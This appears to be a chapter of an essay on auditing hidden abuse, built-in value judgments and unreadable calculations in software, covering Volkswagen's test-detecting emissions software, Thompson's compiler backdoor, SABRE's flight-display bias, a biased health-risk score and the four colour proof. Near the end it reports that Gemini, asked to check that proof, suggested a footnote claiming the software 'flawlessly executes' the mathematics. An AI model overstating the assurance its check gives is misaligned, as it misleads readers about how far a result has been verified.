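Customers can also uncover abuse by reconciling their accounts. The Journal of Accountancy's *Lapping It Up* (2002) describes Nelson, the chief programmer of a New Orleans bank, who needed $15,000 and took it from the closing balance printed on one customer's statement. Because the bank printed statements on different days of the month, he programmed the computer to move the shortfall to other customers' accounts before anyone's next statement was due. The cycle was 29 days long, and he kept borrowing until he had taken $150,000. The scheme failed in February, which had 28 days, when customers came to the bank with statements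 whose opening balances did not match the previous month's closing balances. He served 15 months in prison.

Nobody took any money in Moor's remaining examples of abuse. Copying or watching information leaves the original in place, so an accountant would find no discrepancy in the records. The teenagers who broke in by telephone, a Milwaukee group called the 414s, reached the computers of a New York hospital, a California bank and a government nuclear weapons laboratory. They did it as a prank, but Moor noted that someone with worse motives could do the same and be very hard to detect. He added that employers who secretly monitor their staff can follow phone calls and email as well as the work done at each terminal.

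In one of these cases, the victim worked backwards from the results. Moor tells of a Texas oil company that could not understand why a rival always outbid it for leases in Alaska, until it discovered that the rival was tapping its data lines near its Alaskan terminal. He names neither company and cites no source, so it's hard to know how far to rely on the story. Workers whose employer secretly monitors them are in a worse position than the oil company, because the employer owns the computer and decides who may examine it. The checks in this section mostly exist to protect the owner.

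### Separating duties

Businesses also divide work so that no one person controls a transaction from beginning to end. Under this rule, the people who write a bank's programs cannot alter customers' accounts, and a second person approves changes to the programs. Nelson could change both programs and accounts. The Journal of Accountancy blames him, and also blames the bank's management and auditors for missing this. At Zulily, the same engineer allegedly wrote the code that caused the shortfall and belonged to the team that had to explain it.

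Banks have other controls of this kind. Mitchell claimed that banks kept teams of programmers to check the work of other teams. Parker explains that many banks also encourage or require employees to bank with them, and audit these accounts more closely than others. An employee who steals then has to use a false name or an accomplice. Nelson's bank let him open an account in the name of his elderly uncle.

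Separation of duties does little against people who cooperate. Whiteside describes two programmers at a New York clothing firm who increased the tax withheld from each colleague's weekly pay by two cents, credited the money to their own tax accounts and collected it as refunds. Separation of duties also protects the company rather than its customers, who may be the victims when executives run the scheme. Kabay reports that federal prosecutors charged four executives of a Florida car rental franchise in 1993 with altering a billing program to add five gallons to the tank capacity of their cars. Customers who returned a car without filling it paid between $2 and $15 extra each time for petrol that the tank could not hold. According to the indictment, this happened to at least 47,000 customers.

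### Reading the source code

A more direct approach is to read the program. Parker thought auditors had only two known ways to discover the rounding theft, which were to read the instructions or to recalculate the interest on the programmer's own account. He did not expect much from reading the instructions, because a clever programmer can disguise a few lines and nobody is likely to go through a long program step by step while it seems to be working. It takes less work to compare the program with an older copy that nobody has tampered with and read only the differences. Investigators at Zulily found the alleged edits under the engineer's user accounts, but by then they knew whose work to read. The first of these edits had been in the live code since 18 February.

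Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, argued in his 1984 Turing Award lecture that a program may still contain hidden abuse after auditors have read every line and found nothing wrong. People write programs as source code, which other people can read, but the computer runs machine instructions. A compiler translates the source code into those instructions, and a compiler that someone has tampered with can add something that isn't in the source code. Thompson described one that detects when it is compiling the program that checks passwords, and makes that program also accept a secret password that Thompson chose.

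So far, an auditor could find the trick by reading the compiler's source code. Thompson's second step prevents this. People normally use the existing version of a compiler to compile the next one, so he makes the altered compiler detect when it is compiling a compiler and insert both tricks into the result. Then he deletes the tricks from the source code. The source code of both the compiler and the password program is now clean, but each new compiler that people build with the old one still contains the tricks. Thompson concluded that people cannot fully trust a program unless they wrote all of it themselves, including the tools used to build it.

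Auditors can check for abuse hidden in a compiler whose source code looks clean, using a method that David A. Wheeler later worked out in detail. The auditor compiles the suspect compiler's clean source code with a second, independently written compiler. The result is a working compiler that should behave exactly as the source code specifies, though its machine instructions will look different because a different compiler produced them. The auditor then uses this new compiler to compile the same source code again. The output should be identical, bit for bit, to what the suspect compiler produces when it compiles itself. If it is not, the suspect compiler contains something that its source code does not explain. The bank clerks in the 1967 case did something similar by accident when they processed the accounts without the computer.

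The second compiler can have bugs or even contain malicious code, as long as it does not contain the same trick. This is a much weaker requirement than Thompson's, because an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in compatible ways. The method works only with a compiler that always gives the same output for the same input, and a difference may have an innocent cause. Matching outputs show only that the machine instructions correspond to the source code. If the theft is in the source code, even an uncorrupted compiler will carry it into the program.

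### Testing in real conditions

Auditors can also ignore the code and check what the program does, but tests have a pattern, and a dishonest programmer can learn it. Kabay describes a case from October 1998, when prosecutors in Los Angeles charged four men with putting chips in petrol pumps to overstate how much customers had bought. Customers complained that the pumps had sold them more than their tanks could hold. The fraud was hard to prove at first because the chips delivered the right amount for purchases of five or ten gallons, the amounts inspectors typically used in tests. At Zulily, the engineer's notes included a way to exclude purchases made from the company's network, so a colleague who tested the checkout from the office would have paid the normal price.

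Volkswagen did the same thing to regulators for years. According to a criminal complaint that Automotive Fleet summarised, its engineers began designing a new diesel engine for the American market in 2006 and realised that it could not meet the stricter emissions standards taking effect in 2007. They also had performance targets. Instead of giving up either, they designed software that could tell whether a car was being tested.

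Regulators test emissions in a laboratory, with the car's driven wheels turning on rollers. The Truth About Cars' *Volkswagen Updated Emissions Cheat in 2014, Hid It From EPA and CARB* (2016) explains how easily a modern car's sensors can detect this, because the front wheels move while the rear wheels stand still, which rarely happens on a road. When Volkswagen's software detected a test, it turned on the full emissions controls. During normal driving it reduced them, and the cars then emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal standard, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Nearly 600,000 cars in the United States had the software.

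None of the earlier checks was likely to uncover this. No money was missing from any account. Dividing the work would not have helped, because the people who should have stopped the engineers worked for the same company. Even IAV, an outside engineering firm, had helped design and test the software. It agreed to pay a $35 million penalty in a separate Justice Department prosecution. Outsiders could not simply read the source code, which belonged to the manufacturers.

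Researchers at West Virginia University found the problem by putting portable measuring equipment in diesel cars and driving them on ordinary roads. Two Volkswagen models emitted far more nitrogen oxides than the standard allowed, although the same cars passed when regulators tested them on rollers. A BMW in the same study mostly stayed within the limit on the road, so the equipment and the driving could not fully explain the Volkswagen results. The researchers wanted to know how clean American diesels were in daily use and were not looking for cheating, but their method happened to remove the signs that the software used to recognize a test.

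The measurements showed that the cars behaved differently on the road, but not why. Volkswagen at first denied using any such software. It had updated the cheat in 2014 and hidden the change from regulators. It eventually admitted the cheating, and the EPA issued a notice of violation on 18 September 2015. In 2017 the company pleaded guilty to conspiracy to defraud the United States and Volkswagen's customers, obstruction of justice, and importing cars using false statements. It agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, serve three years of probation, and accept an independent monitor.

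Road test results vary because hills, traffic and weather all affect emissions. Researchers can easily detect a car that emits many times the limit, but a manufacturer that exceeded it by a tenth could probably attribute the excess to the weather. Road tests also cannot establish intent. For that, investigators needed the company's internal documents, and according to the Justice Department, the obstruction charge was for destroying them.

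## Finding the value judgments built into a program

Volkswagen's engineers knew what their software was for, but what Moor calls invisible programming values may get into a program without anyone knowing. A programmer who does what her client asked, in good faith, can still settle questions that the client never thought about and that the program's users will never hear of.

Like the builder in Moor's comparison, the programmer has to make such choices. The plans for a house may not give the height of the kitchen worktop, but the builder has to put it at some height, and any height suits some cooks better than others. A specification that left no such choices would be as detailed as the program itself, and whoever wrote it would have made the choices instead.

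A programmer's choices are usually harder to notice than a kitchen designer's. A cook will notice a low worktop within a day or so because her back hurts, but someone who uses a program normally sees only the results of the programmer's choices and has no other version to compare them with.

Moor lists some choices that a programmer must make even for a completely unbiased airline reservation service: whether to list the airlines alphabetically, whether to show more than one at a time, whether to include flights just before the time the customer asked for, and how long after that time the list should run. Two US airlines made a great deal of money from choices like these, minor as they seem.

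### How SABRE ordered its flights

In the mid-1970s American Airlines and United began putting terminals in travel agents' offices. Each airline's system also listed competitors' flights, since agents would have had little use for it otherwise. According to the Seventh Circuit's decision in *United Air Lines, Inc. v. C.A.B.* (1985), 43 per cent of US travel agencies, measured by revenue, used American's system, SABRE, and 27 per cent used United's, Apollo. Agents sold 57 per cent of all airline tickets through such systems.

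The reservation systems ranked flights by features that were supposed to reflect what passengers wanted. Rezendes (1988), an official of the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, told a House subcommittee in *Competition in the Airline Computerized Reservation System Industry* that nonstop flights ranked above one-stop flights, direct flights above connections, and flights near the requested time above less convenient ones. He said that before November 1984 the airlines that owned the systems typically biased the display in favour of their own flights.

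The judges in Chicago gave an invented example of how an owner could do this. United has a flight from Denver to New York at 12:25, Frontier has an identical one at noon, and a customer wants to leave around noon. United programs its system to add a 30-minute penalty to Frontier's flight when ranking the two. Frontier's flight now counts as 30 minutes from the requested time and United's as 25, so United's comes first.

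The screen still showed the true departure times, and the judges thought a moderately alert agent would not be fooled. But the screen had room for only eight flights, and a few devices like this could push a convenient flight onto the next screen, which appeared only if the agent pressed a button. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that many agents were said to sell from the first screen, or even the first line. American's research in the early 1980s reportedly found that agents chose a flight from the first screen 92 per cent of the time, and the top line more than half the time.

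Those shares do not prove much on their own, because an honest ranking would also put the best flight near the top. The owners' own estimates are better evidence. Rezendes testified that, by those estimates, having a system in agents' offices had increased the owners' airline revenues by 9 to 24 per cent before the government intervened.

American's president, Robert Crandall, told Congress in 1983 that the preferential display of the airline's flights was "the competitive raison d'être for having created the system in the first place". His testimony shows what the company intended, but it does not settle the question Moor had left open, whether a programmer of such a service was engaged in abuse. By then Congress and the rest of the industry also knew about the bias. Passengers booking by phone were the least likely to know, because they never saw the screen.

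According to GAO's *Airline Competition* (1986), American and United regarded their profits as a justifiable return on innovation and enterprise. Their argument had some merit, since they had built something new and useful. Rezendes disagreed, arguing that only these two airlines had had route networks large enough to make the investment worthwhile, and that they owed those networks to federal regulators. A more basic objection is that passengers had not agreed to take worse flights to reward the innovation. In its 2003 comments on the rules, the Department of Justice said that display bias, unlike some advertising, does not help people make an informed purchase, and that consumers have little chance of noticing it because it is aimed at the agent.

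Moor says that Braniff, an airline that went bankrupt in 1982, sued American on the grounds that the bias had contributed to its financial difficulties, but he gives no date or reference. The claim is plausible, since both airlines were based in Dallas, where SABRE later had 91 per cent of the market. But Braniff had other troubles, including a bitter fare war that was draining both companies, according to a Los Angeles Times (1985) report on a separate lawsuit. In that suit, the government alleged that American had proposed to Braniff that they both raise fares by 20 per cent, and that Braniff's chief executive had refused. We therefore can't tell from the bankruptcy how much harm the display did.

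### The 1984 rule

In July 1984 the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated airlines and was in its last months, prohibited airlines from biasing the reservation systems they owned, effective that November. The rule allowed bias against certain foreign airlines, and the Board had no authority over the one system that no airline owned. United challenged the rule in court in Chicago and lost.

Rezendes reported that the owners' extra revenue fell only modestly after the rule, from 9–24 per cent to 9–15 per cent by the owners' estimates. The Department of Transportation, which had taken over from the Board, estimated it at 12–40 per cent for the same period. The Department attributed the remaining extra revenue to a "halo effect", meaning that agents favoured the airline they already did business with.

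Goodwill may not be the whole explanation. Some airlines complained of what GAO called "architectural bias", which comes from a system's design rather than the order of its list. An owner usually kept its own seat records in the same computers as the reservation system, while other airlines' records had to come from elsewhere. Agents therefore got fresher and more reliable information about the owner's flights, and presumably learned to prefer them. This could have followed from a sensible decision about where to store data, without anyone intending to favour the owner, and an auditor who examined only the ranking would have missed it.

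Even so, the Department of Justice concluded in 2003 that the rules against display bias had worked and been fairly easy to enforce, unlike most of the other rules for the industry. It had also recognized the need for them, because the owners had found that even small changes in a flight's prominence could divert many passengers.

### Three flights and no neutral order

By 2003 the rules prohibited a system from using an airline's identity to rank its flights, but did not specify what to use instead. An invented example shows how much choice this left. A traveller asks for a flight at 9:00, and there are three, all within one time zone.

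| Flight | Leaves | Arrives | Wait after 9:00 | Journey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9:00 | 15:00 | 0 minutes | 360 minutes |
| B | 9:40 | 13:00 | 40 minutes | 200 minutes |
| C | 10:30 | 13:40 | 90 minutes | 190 minutes |

Flight A is at the top if the program lists the nearest departure first, B if it lists the earliest arrival first, and C if it lists the shortest journey first. None of these rules mentions an airline, and a specification could describe any of them as "show the most convenient flight first". An agent who sells the flight on the top line will sell a different ticket under each rule.

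All three rules give each flight a score equal to its journey time plus *w* times its wait, and list the lowest score first. They differ only in *w*, the number of minutes of travelling that the programmer thinks are as bad as one minute of waiting. A scores 360, B scores 200 + 40*w*, and C scores 190 + 90*w*. C comes first if *w* is below 0.2, B if it is between 0.2 and 4, and A if it is above 4. Earliest arrival sets *w* to 1, so it counts a minute of waiting the same as a minute of travelling. The programmer must choose some value for *w*, even if she never writes it down, and it will suit some travellers and some airlines better than others.

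An airline that flew A and owned the system could set *w* at 5 and truthfully say that many customers like to leave on time. A programmer who wanted to avoid this might list the flights alphabetically, but that would always put American ahead of Braniff and United. Shuffling the flights would be fair to the airlines but would treat the traveller's time as worth nothing.

Airlines can also adapt to the rule a system uses. In 1986 Delta complained to the government that American was publishing a "sham schedule", with shorter journey times than it intended to achieve, because SABRE displayed shorter journeys more prominently. American denied it. In the invented example, if the program ranks by journey time, the airline that flies B can take the top line from C by cutting 11 minutes from its published journey time, without flying any faster.

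Even so, a rule that a traveller would accept if somebody explained it to her is better than one that only the owner would want. The Department of Transportation once proposed a similar test, that displays should rest on criteria rationally related to consumers' preferences. According to the Federal Register (1997), the department put the proposal off for a wider review of the rules.

American Airlines had meanwhile given up SABRE, which became an independent company in March 2000, and other US airlines sold their systems too. The Department of Justice still advised keeping the display rule, because an airline could pay a system to favour it. The Department of Transportation instead ended the rules in 2004, after 20 years, though it said it meant to keep monitoring the industry (Federal Register, 2004).

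Seven years later Sabre was biasing its display against American, which had been trying to get agents to connect to it directly. Skift (2014) reported that Sabre responded by making American's flights difficult to find. Sabre took an after-tax settlement charge of $222 million, and paid American $100 million in December 2012 and another $100 million a year later. The Department of Justice had predicted that an independent system might sell bias to the highest bidder, but Sabre used bias in its own dispute with an airline.

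A new rule followed in 2016 and was still in force in July 2026. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Electronic Airline Information Systems* (2016) covers websites as well as agents' screens, and requires that the criteria the user selects determine which flights come first. A system may still favour an airline, but every page of results must then carry a notice at the top that the flights are not in "neutral order". The example of the three flights suggests that no order is neutral, but letting travellers set *w* themselves is a reasonable substitute. The programmer still chooses the default, which the rule permits so long as it is not deceptive, and many people probably never change it.

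Airlines can also influence bookings through payments to travel agents, which a rule about the order of a list would do little to address. In 2021 American sued Sabre over a new display that arranged fares on "shelves". Cranky Flier's *American Sues Sabre to Stop Being Biased and Sloppy* (2021) reported that Delta had apparently agreed to pay agents more for booking from the higher shelves, which American saw as an incentive to sell Delta's tickets instead of its own.

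### The simulator at Three Mile Island

SABRE's bias had an owner who defended it. Moor's other example had none. On 28 March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania lost much of its cooling water and partly melted. According to Moor, the Kemeny Commission, which investigated the accident, found that the operators had trained on a simulator that could not produce simultaneous, independent malfunctions, and these were what they then faced. (John Kemeny, who chaired it, was president of Moor's own college, Dartmouth.)

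This is close to what the commission found, though not the same. The simulator belonged to Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied the reactor system and did part of the training under contract. The commission did find that the training had not prepared operators for accidents with several failures. But it found specifically that the program could not show the water level rising in the pressurizer while the coolant pressure fell. The pressurizer is a tank that keeps the cooling water under pressure, and operators judged how much water the reactor had by the level in this tank. During the accident a valve on the pressurizer stuck open, and the level rose as water escaped. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply.

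A single stuck valve can produce that pair of readings. So the program's model of how the reactor behaved was incomplete, as was its set of fault combinations, and adding more faults would not necessarily have corrected the model.

Moor put the gap down to a programming decision, but the commission traced the neglect of multiple failures further back. When a company applied for a licence to build a plant, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had it concentrate on the consequences of single failures, and the training followed the same pattern. The company's training staff also had little contact with its reactor designers and did not know the precise procedures in use at the plant. The assumption that failures come one at a time was openly part of the licensing process, but nobody seems to have noticed that it was also built into the simulator.

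The licensing examinations did not reveal the problem either. Candidates from Three Mile Island scored above the national average, as one would expect if the examiners shared the assumption, since they would then have been unlikely to write questions that exposed it.

### Is an unnoticed assumption a value?

It seems odd to say that a simulator contains a value because it leaves out an accident. The philosopher Joseph Pitt would say that neither the simulator nor SABRE contains one. *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (Swoboda and Lauwaert, 2024) explains that, for Pitt, a value is somebody's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, which motivates what they do. On this account, the value behind SABRE belonged to American Airlines' managers, and the accident may have been left out of the simulator without anyone endorsing the omission.

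Swoboda and Lauwaert reply that people who say a technology carries a value almost always mean only that its design alone gives good reason to expect results in line with that value. They also describe values by their function, which is ranking options. They apply this mainly to AI systems that pursue goals by themselves, but a flight display ranks options too. On this view, SABRE carried a value before 1984, even if one insists that the value belonged to American Airlines.

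The simulator is a harder case. It divided accidents into those worth rehearsing and those that weren't, which is a value judgment if every ranking is one. But by that standard every omission is also a value judgment, even one made out of ignorance, and the term is no longer very useful.

A better test is how people respond when someone points the assumption out. It was a mistake if they correct it and feel they have lost nothing, and a value if they defend it or agree to change it only in exchange for something else. Crandall defended his display before Congress. The simulator's owners reprogrammed it shortly after the accident, and there's no sign that anyone wanted to keep the old version. By this test the simulator's assumption was mostly a mistake, though one can imagine a manager in 1978 refusing to pay for rehearsing an accident that the regulator did not ask about, which would have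 been a judgment about how much safety was worth.

The distinction matters for assigning blame and deciding what to do next, but it matters less for finding the assumption, since an auditor has to find it before anyone can be asked to defend it.

### Where bias comes from

*Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), by Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, sorts bias into three kinds, a classification more useful for finding value judgments. They call a computer system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others. Preexisting bias comes from institutions, practices or attitudes that existed before the system. Technical bias comes from technical limits or from the way designers solve a technical problem. Emergent bias appears only after people start using the system, often because the users or their circumstances differ from what the designers expected.

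Airline reservation systems show all three kinds of bias. American's preference for selling its own seats was preexisting bias, because the airline had it before it had a computer. A screen with room for only eight flights puts whichever airline comes ninth at a disadvantage, which is technical bias. If Delta was right about the published schedules, there was also emergent bias, because a rule that was fair when the programmer wrote it became unfair once an airline learned to exploit it.

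The types of bias suggest different checks. An auditor can find preexisting bias by asking who paid for the program and what they wanted, and technical bias by reading the design. Emergent bias is not there on the first day, so the auditor has to go back after a year or two. The classification does not cover the simulator, because it was wrong for everyone and did not treat some people less fairly than others.

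### A procedure

Suppose an auditor has a program, its specification, and some way of running it. She could proceed as follows.

1. List the choices that the specification left open. For a flight display, Moor's questions are a good start. It helps to look at another program written for the same job, because wherever the two give different answers, the specification probably left something open.
2. Change one choice at a time and run the program again on the same cases. In the invented example, suppose there is also a flight D that leaves at 8:50 and arrives at 11:50. It has the earliest arrival and the shortest journey of all, but a program that lists only flights after the requested time will never show it, whatever the value of *w*.
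3. See who gains and who loses from each change. This means counting by group (airlines, early risers, people with connections to make), since an average can hide a large loss to a few people.
4. Record which option the programmer took and why. Some companies now publish specifications of how their AI models should behave, which serves part of this purpose.

Most choices will turn out not to matter, and the auditor can then ignore them. Those that do matter need a reason that the people they disadvantage could at least understand. "It was the default" is a common and honest answer, but it doesn't justify the choice.

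The weak point is the list of choices, because an auditor can't vary a choice she hasn't noticed. Comparing two programs doesn't reveal an assumption that both teams shared. Another company's simulator might well have had the same gap if it had been used to train operators for the same licences. The best protection is probably to include people who work with the thing the program represents, such as reactor designers. At Babcock & Wilcox, the designers had little to do with the training.

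Brey (2000), in *Method in Computer Ethics*, argued that Moor had concentrated too much on problems people already recognised, and that a large part of computer ethics should consist of revealing the moral importance of systems that seem neutral. In his method, the investigator first takes a widely shared value, such as privacy or fairness, in a loose everyday sense, and examines how the system's features support or undermine it. She then uses moral theory to make a more exact judgment. Brey put theory second so that people who reject a particular theory can still accept the findings.

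This works well for the third step because it tells the auditor which losses to look for. But an auditor who starts this way will find the values they were already looking for. Brey's key values are justice, autonomy, democracy and privacy, and the simulator would have passed a check against these four. Deborah Johnson's view that values run through all the decisions computers make would suggest a longer list.

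### The health-risk score

The best-known example of researchers doing something like this comes from health care. American hospitals use commercial programs to pick out patients with complex needs for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers, Christine Vogeli and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied one widely used program at a large teaching hospital, with records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The program gave each patient a risk score without using race as an input, and the hospital automatically considered anyone in the top 3 per cent for the extra help.

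Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Among patients with scores in the top 3 per cent, black patients had 26 per cent more chronic illnesses than white patients, an average of 4.8 compared with 3.8. The hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest needs, but need is hard to measure, so the program predicted the cost of each patient's care instead. Care for black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, largely because black patients had less access to care, and the program scored them as if they were healthier.

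The usual comparison of predictions with bills would not have caught this, because the program predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues could see the problem because they also had the patients' medical records and could compare the score with what the hospital cared about.

The researchers then trained new versions of the program on the same data, changing only what it predicted. One version predicted cost and another predicted the number of active chronic illnesses. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group in the cost version and 26.7 per cent in the illness version. A choice that might have taken up one line of a specification nearly doubled their share. In a separate calculation on the original program, the researchers estimated that removing the difference in health would have raised the Black share of patients picked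 for extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

In Friedman and Nissenbaum's terms, this is preexisting bias, because access to care was unequal before the program existed. The bias entered through the choice to predict cost, which looked like a technical convenience because insurers and hospitals already have cost data. An insurer that wanted to save money might choose that target deliberately and defend it. But it was the wrong target for a hospital that wanted to help the sickest people, and nobody seems to have asked which of these purposes the program was meant to serve.

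The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients, found the same pattern, and worked with the researchers on a version that predicted health along with cost. The new version reduced the excess of chronic illness among Black patients at the same score by 84 per cent. In October 2019 New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum sold the program, and asked it to show that the program was not discriminatory or stop using it. Obermeyer and others later published the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021), which advises organisations to list the algorithms they use and compare what each one ought to predict with what it does predict.

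Federal rules have moved more slowly. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule barring hospitals and insurers that receive federal money from discriminating through the tools they use to support decisions about care. From May 2025 they also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex, age or similar characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. The program in the 2019 study did not use race as an input, so this requirement would not have led a hospital to identify it.

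## Checking a calculation too long for anyone to read

An auditor looking for value judgments can at least read the program that contains them, but reading the program is not enough to check a complex calculation, Moor's third kind of invisibility. Moor took his example from pure mathematics, where nobody was hiding anything and the question had a definite answer.

### How the four colour proof works

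The four colour theorem is the claim that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that countries sharing a stretch of border have different colours. Each country must be in one piece, and two that touch only at a point may have the same colour. Francis Guthrie conjectured this in 1852, and Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it at the University of Illinois in 1976 (Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues, 2026, *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations*).

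The proof supposes that some maps need five colours and considers one with the fewest countries. Any map with fewer countries needs at most four colours. If this smallest counterexample contained a country with only three neighbours, the map without that country could be coloured with four colours. The neighbours would use at most three of them, leaving one for the missing country, so the whole map would need only four colours. The smallest counterexample therefore can't contain a country with three neighbours. Mathematicians call a pattern of countries "reducible" if the smallest counterexample can't contain it.

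A country with four neighbours takes a little more work. Suppose its neighbours, in order around it, are red, green, blue and yellow. If no chain of red and blue countries connects the red neighbour to the blue one, we can swap red and blue in every such chain that starts at the red neighbour. That neighbour turns blue, which frees red for the country in the middle. If a chain does connect them, it separates the green neighbour from the yellow one, so we can swap green and yellow on the green neighbour's side, which frees green.

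Every flat map has at least one country with five or fewer neighbours, so the proof would be complete if the same trick worked for five. Alfred Kempe published a proof along these lines in 1879, and Percy Heawood found the mistake in it 11 years later.

Appel and Haken instead used larger patterns, each made up of several neighbouring countries. They needed an "unavoidable" list, meaning that any smallest counterexample must contain at least one pattern on it. If every pattern on such a list is also reducible, there can be no smallest counterexample, and so no counterexample at all.

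To show that a list is unavoidable, mathematicians give each country a number equal to six minus the number of its neighbours. The total is always positive. A set of "discharging" rules then moves amounts between nearby countries without changing the total, so some country must end up with a positive number. The mathematicians then show that one of the patterns on the list must be close to that country. *Intensive use of computing resources for dominations in grids* (2020) reports that Appel and Haken used 487 such rules, and that they and Haken's daughter, Dorothea Blostein, did a great deal of checking by hand.

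Computers showed that the patterns were reducible. For each pattern, a program went through every colouring of the surrounding ring of countries and checked whether it could be extended to the countries inside, either immediately or after swapping colours along chains. A ring of 14 countries has 199,291 colourings, even when those that differ only in the names of the colours are counted as one. Appel and Haken began with roughly 2,000 patterns and later reduced the number (the published counts include 1,482 and 1,476). According to *Mathematical Proofs of Two Conjectures* (2009), the work took 1,200 hours on three computers, which made ten billion decisions. That paper also claims to prove the theorem without a computer, but Inoue and colleagues write that every correct proof so far has used one.

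### Examining a part

A person checking one of the computer's decisions every second, day and night, would need about 317 years to check all ten billion.

Moor noted that any part of the work can be inspected, but this helps less here than at a bank. The rounding theft affected about half the accounts, so a small sample could expose it. A proof fails if even one pattern on the list is not reducible. If exactly one of 1,482 patterns were wrong, a reader who checked 100 at random would have about a 7 per cent chance of picking it.

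Checking a sample of patterns by hand gives some evidence that the program is correct. The program used the same instructions for every pattern, so a mistake in them would probably have affected many patterns, including some simple enough to check. But this only gives a reason to trust the program in general, and a mathematical proof is supposed to hold in every case.

### Is it a proof?

Moor wrote that the conjecture "was proved correct", although he also called the proof largely invisible. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko had already argued, in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), that mathematicians could accept the theorem only by changing their idea of a proof. He thought that an ordinary proof convinces mathematicians, can be read by a mathematician from beginning to end, and could in principle be written out in formal logic. Appel and Haken's proof was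 convincing and could probably be written out formally, but nobody could read through the part the computer had done.

Tymoczko regarded the computer run as an experiment. People believe the patterns are reducible partly because they believe the machine worked properly, which depends on physics and engineering. He concluded that the four colour theorem was the first theorem mathematicians knew from experience rather than by reasoning alone, and that mathematics had therefore become partly empirical.

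Tymoczko told a story about Simon, a mathematical genius on Mars. At first other Martians check Simon's proofs and find them correct. Later he announces results, explaining that he has verified them but the proofs are too long to write down, and "Simon says" becomes an accepted step in Martian proofs. Tymoczko thought that "the computer says" was the same kind of step, though people have better evidence that computers are reliable than the Martians have for Simon.

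Paul Teller replied in 1980 that checking an argument is how people find out whether it is a proof, not part of what makes it one. On his view, Appel and Haken had changed how mathematicians check proofs but not the concept of proof. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker argued the same year that the reliance on experience was not new. Anyone who multiplies two large numbers on paper assumes that the method is sound, that she carried it out correctly and that the answer she wrote down is the one she got. These are also assumptions about the world, and mathematicians had been making them for centuries.

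Saul Kripke had made a related point in his 1970 lectures, *Naming and Necessity*. Someone who learns from a computer that a large number is prime knows it from experience, though someone else could have worked it out by reasoning. So how a person came to know a theorem doesn't determine what kind of truth it is.

Detlefsen and Luker have the stronger argument about novelty, and Kempe's mistake supports them, since his proof was short enough for anyone to read and the error still went unnoticed for 11 years. But their reply doesn't make the computer's work any easier to check. If belief in a long calculation was always a matter of evidence, the practical problem is to get better evidence, and mathematicians spent the following decades doing so.

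### Shorter, longer and formal proofs

Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas first tried to check Appel and Haken's proof but soon gave up. They complained that even the part meant to be checked by hand was so complicated that, as far as they knew, nobody had verified all of it. So the doubts were about the human part of the proof at least as much as the computer part.

Robertson, Sanders and colleagues published their own proof of the four-color theorem in 1997, with the same structure as the earlier one but only 633 patterns and 32 discharging rules. In *Reducibility in the Four-Color Theorem* (2014), they say exactly where it depends on a computer. The 1997 article gave no proof of two lemmas (intermediate results) and only reported that they had verified them by computer. They released the programs and the data so that anyone could rerun the programs or write new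 ones.

John Steinberger's *An unavoidable set of D-reducible configurations* (2009) gives a longer proof. It uses only the simplest type of reducible pattern, called D-reducible, which avoids a safety check that the other type requires, but it needs 2,822 patterns and more computer time. This is often a good tradeoff when the worry is a mistake in the program, because a simple program that runs for longer is easier to trust than a clever one that finishes sooner.

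Georges Gonthier, a computer scientist at Microsoft Research, completed a different kind of check in 2005. He used proof assistant software called Coq, which accepts a mathematical proof only if each step follows by fixed logical rules. A small part of the software, the kernel, checks every step. Other parts may search for steps or fill in routine details, and mistakes there do no harm because the kernel rejects any step that doesn't follow.

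Gonthier translated the whole 1997 argument into this form, including the parts written in ordinary prose. He also wrote the pattern-testing program in Coq, proved there that it does what it should, and ran it. Believing the result requires trusting Coq's kernel, which is far smaller and has also been tested by many other proofs, but it doesn't require reading the program or the ten billion decisions or their equivalent. *Intensive use of computing resources for dominations in grids* even states that all doubts about the theorem disappeared in 2005.

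The newest proof is even larger, and no proof assistant has checked it. To colour maps faster, Inoue and colleagues had to show that every map contains many reducible patterns that do not touch each other, while earlier proofs needed only one pattern. Their list has more than 8,200 patterns. Their programs sort through more than 2<sup>100</sup> possible neighbourhoods by grouping them, and run in a couple of hours on a computer with 256 processor cores. Inoue and colleagues write that no human needs to look at the patterns.

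They give two reasons for not using a proof assistant. The calculation is much bigger than Gonthier's, so it needs an efficient programming language (they used C++), and a proof assistant could check it only if it had an accepted formal description of that language and its libraries. Instead they divided the work for human readers, who can check that the method is right, check separately that the code follows the method, and then run the code. They also asked Gemini, Google's AI model, to check the proof, and they warn that this guarantees nothing. But they include a footnote, at Gemini's suggestion, that describes the check as ensuring that the software "flawlessly executes the deductive mathematics". Readers can rerun the C++ code but have no comparable way to check Gemini's approval.

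### Checking an answer without repeating the work

Gonthier's method works because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. It may take a long time to discover that 8,051 is 83 times 97, but anyone can confirm it in a minute with a pencil. The two factors are a certificate, extra output that lets a person check a result with far less work than it took to find. Someone with a good certificate doesn't need to know how the computer found the answer or whether the program was reliable.

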